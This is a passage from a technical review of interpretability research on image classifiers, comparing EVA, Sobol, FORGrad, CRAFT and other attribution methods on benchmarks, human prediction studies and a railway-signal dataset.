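Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet. The MNIST network has five fully connected layers with 480 hidden neurons in all. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers and classifies 75% of the test pictures correctly.

| Test | EVA | Best other method | RISE |
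|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.185 (SmoothGrad) | 0.248 |
| MNIST, Insertion (higher) | 0.736 | 0.633 (Saliency) | 0.558 |
| MNIST, μFidelity (higher) | 0.428 | 0.378 (Saliency) | 0.133 |
| MNIST, Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> (lower) | 0.069 | 0.061 (Greedy-AS) | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-10, Deletion | 0.164 | 0.171 (Saliency) | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-10, Insertion | 0.290 | 0.326 (Grad-CAM++) | 0.273 |
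| CIFAR-10, μFidelity | 0.352 | 0.157 (RISE) | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10, Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> | 0.025 | 0.013 (Greedy-AS) | 0.385 |
| ImageNet, Deletion | 0.070 | 0.051 (SmoothGrad) | 0.074 |
| ImageNet, Insertion | 0.289 | 0.285 (Grad-CAM++) | 0.276 |
| ImageNet, μFidelity | 0.048 | 0.154 (RISE) | 0.154 |
| ImageNet, Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> | 0.758 | 0.612 (Greedy-AS) | 0.818 |

On MNIST, EVA is clearly the best on three of the four scores and second to Greedy-AS on the fourth. Greedy-AS has an advantage on that score because it uses the same attack as the score. On CIFAR-10, EVA has a large lead on μFidelity and a small one on Deletion. The comparison leaves out Sobol and HSIC, although the paper discusses both.

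The ImageNet results come from a different method because the classifier, VGG16, is too large for the tighter bounds. Fel and colleagues split the network at its penultimate layer, which has 4,096 activations. They run randomly perturbed copies of the image through the first part and record the lowest and highest value of each activation. They then propagate these ranges through the rest of the network as if they were verified.

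The paper acknowledges that this hybrid gives up the guarantee. A sample can miss the extreme values, so the recorded ranges may be too narrow. They can also be too wide in another sense, because they allow combinations of activations that no picture produces. The split comes before the last of VGG16's sixteen layers of weights, so sampling covers the other fifteen. The hybrid's results are also weaker than those on MNIST. EVA comes first on Insertion by 0.004, second on Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> and fifth on Deletion. On μFidelity, it is second according to the paper's text but third in its table, behind RISE and Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM).

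The paper's captions are inconsistent about how many heatmaps the timings cover, so only the ratios are usable. Greedy-AS took 260 times as long as EVA on MNIST and about 360 times as long on CIFAR-10. RISE also took longer than EVA on both datasets, but less than twice as long. On ImageNet, EVA took more than five times as long as RISE.

### How much verification contributes

To isolate the effect of verification, Fel and colleagues tested a version of EVA that estimates the overlap from random perturbations and proves nothing.

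| Score | MNIST, sampled | MNIST, verified | CIFAR-10, sampled | CIFAR-10, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.184 | 0.164 |
| Insertion (higher) | 0.621 | 0.736 | 0.270 | 0.290 |
| μFidelity (higher) | 0.378 | 0.428 | 0.397 | 0.352 |
| Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> (lower) | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

EVA with verified bounds beats its sampled version on three scores for MNIST but only two for CIFAR-10. On MNIST Deletion, the sampled version is already far ahead of SmoothGrad's 0.185, so most of EVA's gain over SmoothGrad comes from how the EVA score is defined. On MNIST Insertion and μFidelity, the sampled version does no better than Saliency, so EVA's whole lead over Saliency comes from verification. The clearest benefit of verification is speed, since sampling took 11 times as long on MNIST and 15 times as long on CIFAR-10.

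Greedy-AO, a version of EVA that uses adversarial attacks to search for the overlap, did much worse than EVA on MNIST Deletion (0.237) and slightly better on CIFAR-10 Deletion (0.162). It took more than 200 times as long on both datasets.

Fel and colleagues also ran EVA on MNIST with four ways of calculating the bounds. The first column of numbers shows the average of *U*, so a lower value means tighter bounds.

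| Bounds | Average *U* | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |

The tightest bounds score best, but Forward is much tighter than IBP and slightly worse on all four scores. The results therefore only partly support their conclusion that tighter bounds give better explanations. The example with three variables suggests a reason. Looseness that is the same for every region cancels when one bound is subtracted from the other, so only uneven looseness changes the ranking. With IBP alone, EVA scores worse than Saliency on Insertion and μFidelity, so its lead on those scores depends on the tight bounds, which were feasible only for the small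 MNIST network.

### Later explanations with guarantees

Another line of research seeks guarantees about the explanation itself. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if no permitted change to the other pixels can alter the predicted class while the set keeps its values. It is minimal if removing any pixel breaks this guarantee. EVA already calculates a number that can prove sufficiency, since region *u* is sufficient if *U*(*B*<sub>u</sub>) is zero or less, but it uses that number only for ranking. In *FAME*, Boumazouza and colleagues, who include EVA's co-author Mélanie Ducoffe, criticise hybrid approaches such as EVA because they often fail to preserve the mathematical properties of an explanation.

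The standard algorithm starts with all pixels fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the decision is still safe, and if it isn't, the algorithm fixes that pixel again. This takes one check per pixel, and each check can take exponential time in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues speed it up by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. An explanation took 122 seconds on average for MNIST, compared with 208 on the full network, and about 20 minutes for CIFAR-10. They also tested Anchors, a popular sampling method that looks for sufficient sets. It took about a second per picture, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST pictures and 3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

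Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels at once. Their linear bound on the class difference gives each pixel a worst-case contribution, and if the contributions of a group add up to less than the available margin, the whole group is safe to free. Testing each pixel separately would not justify freeing the group, because two pixels that are harmless alone can change the decision together. Their networks range from one with 20 hidden neurons to ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10. On ResNet-2B, with shifts limited to 2/255 of the pixel range, the main search took about 32 minutes per picture and freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average, leaving more than half of the picture in the explanation.

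The largest network in this group of papers has 230,000 activations and 17.2 million parameters, about an eighth as many parameters as VGG16. To handle it, De Palma and colleagues accept that a verifier will sometimes run out of time. They sort pixels into three groups: those proved safe to change, those for which the verifier found a change that flips the decision, and those left unresolved. On MNIST this took about 74 minutes per picture and left 457 of 784 pixels outside the safe group, 249 of them unresolved. These figures are averages over only three pictures, and the network had been trained to make verification easier.

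A sufficient set has a precise meaning, but it does not rank its pixels, and one image can have several minimal sets. *Verified SHAP* (2026) is closer to EVA's original aim because it applies verification to importance scores. It computes exact SHAP values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. The paper describes itself as the first work to compute them using ideas from network verification.

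## Comparisons with cheaper methods and tests with people

Sobol needs thousands of forward passes for one heatmap, so its value depends partly on how well methods that need much less computation perform. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel, Serre and colleagues (2024) found that many gradient-based methods score badly because of noise that a simple filter can remove.

### Filtering the noise out of gradients

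Any image, including a heatmap, can be written as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry the broad shapes and high frequencies carry pixel-scale detail. Heatmaps from gradient-based methods contain more high-frequency detail than those from Sobol or RISE, and Muzellec and colleagues traced much of this detail to max-pooling. This operation shrinks a network's internal maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The gradient then passes back only to the position that held this value and is zero at its neighbours, which produces a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the noise comes from the network's design, not its training.

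The fine detail also seems to carry little information. A gradient predicts how a small change in the picture will affect the class score, and this prediction was nearly as accurate after the team removed the high frequencies.

Their filter, FORGrad, converts the gradient into its wave patterns, discards those above a cut-off frequency and converts the rest back. SmoothGrad or any other gradient-based method then proceeds as usual. The best cut-off differs between networks and methods, so the team tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet pictures and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score, which they define as Insertion minus Deletion. They then tested the filter on 1,280 other pictures, with these results for ResNet50. (VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average.)

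| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher) | Seconds per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Saliency, filtered | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.45 | 47 |
| SmoothGrad, filtered | 0.37 | 0.44 | 48 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.46 | 42 |
| VarGrad, filtered | 0.35 | 0.44 | 41 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | 0.43 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.39 | 368 |
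| HSIC | 0.33 | 0.47 | 456 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.47 | 578 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 626 |

Filtered SmoothGrad beat Sobol on faithfulness in about a twelfth of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the team chose its cut-off to maximise this score and did not tune Sobol in the same way. But VarGrad scored 0.36 in 42 seconds without a filter, and Grad-CAM++ came within 0.01 of Sobol in 5 seconds. On this evidence, anyone with access to the gradients has little reason to wait for a Sobol map.

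FORGrad needs gradients, so someone who can only query the model is left with methods such as RISE and Sobol. RISE was well ahead of Sobol on faithfulness and took only 8% longer, whereas in 2021 it had taken twice as long. On μFidelity, Sobol and HSIC were far ahead of RISE and narrowly ahead of everything else. The team found that μFidelity favours maps with a lot of fine detail, even random ones, but Sobol maps are smooth, so this bias cannot explain Sobol's lead.

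Muzellec and colleagues suggest that black-box methods may score well partly because their objectives match the metrics. Occlusion, for example, measures importance much as Deletion tests it, while gradients come from a model trained to classify pictures. Occlusion is an odd example, because its score of 0.20 was worse than almost every other method's in the table. RISE fits the argument better, because it rates a pixel by the model's average score when that pixel is visible, which is close to what Insertion rewards. Sobol hides regions behind a baseline value, as both metrics do, so some of its success in 2021 may have the same cause.

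### What people learn from heatmaps

Faithfulness scores compare a heatmap with the model without testing whether the heatmap is useful to the person reading it. Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict what a model will do. They reasoned that someone who understands the rule behind a model's answers should be able to apply it to new pictures.

They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 723 after screening out uncooperative participants. Each person worked on one of three tasks and saw one kind of explanation. In a training phase, participants saw five pictures with the model's answer for each and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the model's answer for seven new pictures, shown without heatmaps because a heatmap can reveal the answer without explaining anything. They went through this cycle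 of training and testing three times. Participants could look back at the training examples during the test, so it did not depend on memory.

In each task, six groups each saw heatmaps from one method: Saliency, Gradient × Input (which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value), Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or Occlusion. A baseline group saw no explanation. A control group saw maps of what tends to catch the human eye, which don't depend on the model. If any colourful map made people pay more attention, this group would have improved too.

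The measure of success is utility:

Utility-K = P(prediction matches the model after *K* training pictures with explanations) / P(the same after *K* training pictures without explanations)

The overall score is a method's average accuracy over the three sessions divided by the baseline group's average. On the task with huskies and wolves, for example, participants trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model correctly 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, an average of 82.5%. The baseline group was correct 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time, an average of 61.6%. Grad-CAM's score on this task is therefore 1.34.

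The husky and wolf task tested whether people could discover a bias in the model, which had learned to tell the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass. The leaf task tested whether laypeople could pick up an expert strategy. In it, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in veins and edges but not in overall shape. The last task concerned ResNet50's mistakes on ImageNet, where it often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In both animal tasks, the model was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants could not do well just by recognising the animal.

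| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on huskies and wolves, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on leaves. No method helped with the foxes, where participants were often close to guessing. Each session's accuracy for a group comes from about 210 answers, so small differences between methods are unreliable. The study could have missed a small benefit on the foxes, but no method scored above 1.00 there.

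The leaf results look less impressive partly because the baseline group already averaged 75%, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for huskies and wolves. The two tasks are closer when measured by errors avoided. Grad-CAM eliminated 54% of the baseline group's errors on huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad eliminated about 40% on leaves.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results support this only weakly, since the control group did slightly worse than the baseline on two tasks and slightly better on the third. The comparison with this group does show that the gains on huskies and wolves came from the content of the heatmaps.

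### Why the heatmaps failed on the foxes

One of the three explanations the team considered was that the heatmaps for the foxes were less faithful to the model. They measured faithfulness with Deletion and found no such pattern. Across the tasks, the relationship between faithfulness and utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found something similar in a more controlled experiment. Participants learned to predict a simulated AI that classified artificial time series by the peaks and troughs in one region. The researchers knew the AI's true rule, so they could set exactly how correct each explanation was. More correct explanations did not necessarily make people better at predicting the AI. The rule was simple and the data were not photographs, so this finding may not hold for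 image classifiers, but it makes flaws in Deletion a less likely explanation for the earlier result.

Another possible explanation was that the heatmaps were too complicated to read. The team estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the fox maps were no more complex than the others.

Colin and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If it highlights a fox's ears, the model may be responding to their shape, size or colour. When the model is responding to snow behind a husky, knowing the location is enough. To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person. Utility was lower when the regions were more similar, and for the foxes the similarity was high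 with every method.

The correlation is strong, but it covers only three tasks, which also differ in their networks and in how hard they are for people. Any other property that distinguishes the fox task from the other two would also correlate with utility.

### Whether the result covers Sobol and EVA

The study tested six attribution methods, but not Sobol or EVA. The abstract of Fel's thesis is misleading because it introduces Sobol and EVA and then reports that "these methods" turned out to be of little use when tested with actual users. That is also too harsh on the methods the study did test, since heatmaps helped in two of the three tasks. The abstract's next sentence, that the methods fail in complex scenarios but are good enough to reveal biases in simpler ones, is more accurate.

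The argument that heatmaps show where a model looks but not what it sees there also applies to Sobol and EVA, because both produce heatmaps. Their heatmaps are also coarse. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each region of Sobol's 11 by 11 grid is about 20 pixels across, so the map could pick out a fox's ear but not the shape of its tip. EVA's guarantee covers how the model responds to perturbations, but it doesn't identify which property of a region matters.

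Utility scores do not carry over from one task to another. Saliency was among the worst methods on huskies and wolves and among the best on leaves. Occlusion, the method in the study most similar to Sobol, did fairly well on both tasks, and Sobol might do about as well. Sobol's better Deletion scores are no reason to expect more, because Deletion predicted utility poorly. Testing EVA on these tasks would provide little information about verification, since networks as large as ResNet50 are likely to require the hybrid version, which lacks the guarantee.

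### Ranking concepts with Sobol indices

Fel's thesis offers two responses to the failure of heatmaps, one of which is to change the model. If a network relies on strategies unfamiliar to people, even a perfect explanation may be hard to follow, so Fel and his co-authors trained networks to base their decisions on the same parts of a picture as people do. The networks also became more accurate.

The other response is to explain models through concepts, which are recurring visual features, such as fur or snow, that correspond to patterns in a network's activations. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) finds such concepts without human labels and ranks them with Sobol indices. Unlike Sobol, it is a white-box method, because it needs access to the activations.

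CRAFT starts by collecting pictures that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cutting them into crops. It runs the crops through the first part of the network and stores their activations in a table *A*, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *UW*<sup>T</sup>

Each column of *W* is a concept, and *U* records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. A person interprets a concept by looking at the crops where it is strongest. If these seem to mix several things, CRAFT takes the top 10% of them and repeats the procedure at an earlier layer to split the concept into sub-concepts.

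People may recognise a concept that the model hardly uses, so CRAFT has to measure importance separately. It multiplies each concept's strength by a random mask value *M*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations as (*U* ⊙ *M*)*W*<sup>T</sup>, where ⊙ denotes this multiplication, and runs the rest of the network. CRAFT then calculates total Sobol indices in the same way as for regions of a picture, but the masks weaken a concept such as "snow" or "fur" instead of a square of pixels, without adding grey patches to the picture.

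Fel and colleagues compared this ranking with that of TCAV, an older method that uses gradients to rate concepts. When they removed or added concepts in order of importance, as in Deletion and Insertion, the class score changed faster with the Sobol ranking. The test has the bias that Muzellec and colleagues describe, because Sobol indices are also computed by removing concepts.

Later work in Fel's thesis gives less reason to use Sobol indices here if the concepts come from the network's penultimate layer. Only a linear step remains after that layer, so the class score is a weighted sum of the concepts. Sobol indices then have no interactions to capture, and they lose the sign of each concept's contribution. The thesis proves that Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input reach the best possible scores on three faithfulness metrics in this case. LENS, Fel's interactive display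 of the ten main concepts for each ImageNet class, uses the optimal formula for this case instead of Sobol indices.

### Concepts in the same human test

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the same three tasks, along with ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images. One group saw only CRAFT's concepts, and another also saw heatmaps showing where each concept appeared.

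| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With the full version of CRAFT, participants predicted the model's output on huskies and wolves correctly about 94% of the time, far better than with any heatmap. Much of the gain came from showing where each concept appeared, so heatmaps were more useful once people knew which concept each one showed. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was too small to mean much.

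The fox result is a problem for the argument that heatmaps fail because they show where the important regions are but not what matters in them. If that were why heatmaps failed on the foxes, showing participants concepts instead should have helped, but those participants did worse than the ones who had no explanation. Perhaps CRAFT found the wrong concepts, or 15 training pictures were too few to learn such a subtle rule. The model's mistakes on these foxes may also follow no rule that a person could use. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

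A separate experiment tested whether the concepts made sense to people. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. People can evidently see what the crops for a concept have in common, but this is a weaker result than being able to predict what the model will do.

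### The white railway signals

Fel's thesis also applies both heatmaps and concepts to classifying French railway signals. The FRSign dataset contains more than 100,000 pictures of these signals, taken from trains and labelled with six classes. Fel trained a ResNet50 on crops of the signals and put all pictures from each journey in either the training or the test set, so that near-identical pictures would not end up in both. The network reached 92% accuracy.

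Fel compared seven attribution methods on 100 test pictures. Sobol, RISE and SmoothGrad did best on Deletion and Insertion together. For red, yellow and violet signals, the heatmaps highlighted the lamps, as they should. Heatmaps for pictures the network misclassified led Fel to examine those pictures more closely. Some had wrong labels, and in others glare or a recording fault had changed the apparent colour of the light.

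The white signals were puzzling because the network classified them correctly, but the heat was often away from the lamps and its location varied between pictures. Fel then generated artificial pictures that maximised the network's score for "white", and these suggested that the network might be using the outline of the signal's frame.

CRAFT's results were more specific. The most important concept for white signals appeared to be a distortion along the borders of the picture. For red and orange signals, the main concepts were the lamps, which added little to what the heatmaps had already shown. CRAFT also found less important concepts that still contributed to the scores for other colours. Fel suspects that some of these are shortcuts that a heatmap would hide by drawing attention to the hottest area.

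The heatmaps were useful here because they showed a problem with a class that the network identified correctly, and the concepts then suggested what the problem was. Fel treats the border effect as confirmed, but the evidence is his reading of a set of crops. The thesis does not report a direct test, such as cropping or covering the borders and checking whether the network still recognised white signals.

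### Where Fel and Serre have gone since

In his thesis, Fel concludes that attribution methods have not solved the problem of explaining models and often explain them only superficially. He still considers them useful, and recommends combining methods from different groups, such as SmoothGrad, Sobol and Grad-CAM, because he found after inspecting thousands of heatmaps that the methods fall into groups whose members tend to agree. He also calls the Sobol method only a starting point for bringing sensitivity analysis into the field.

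In his thesis, Fel is more critical of the wish for simple explanations. He argues that describing a network's behaviour in only a few dimensions can obscure what it does, and that explanations should often use more dimensions than the network itself. LENS, for instance, contains over 10,000 concepts for a single network. This approach mostly uses attribution methods to rank concepts, but it leaves open how a person could take in thousands of them.

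Fel's research has since moved further in this direction. In *A Beautiful Puzzle*, a Kempner Institute interview about his research fellowship at Harvard, he names a series of papers on the unexamined assumptions behind interpretability methods as his main achievement there. ML Anthology's *Fel, Thomas* lists his papers for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, which include work on concepts in vision models and on the geometry of the models' internal representations.

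In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) write that researchers have spent more than a decade building and comparing methods, including attribution, but have paid little attention to how interpretable the models are or whether newer models are more interpretable. They want the field to use its existing tools to compare models.

Such comparisons still need a trustworthy measure. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas points out that, despite thousands of papers, researchers have not agreed on a definition or a standard test for either attribution or concept-based methods.
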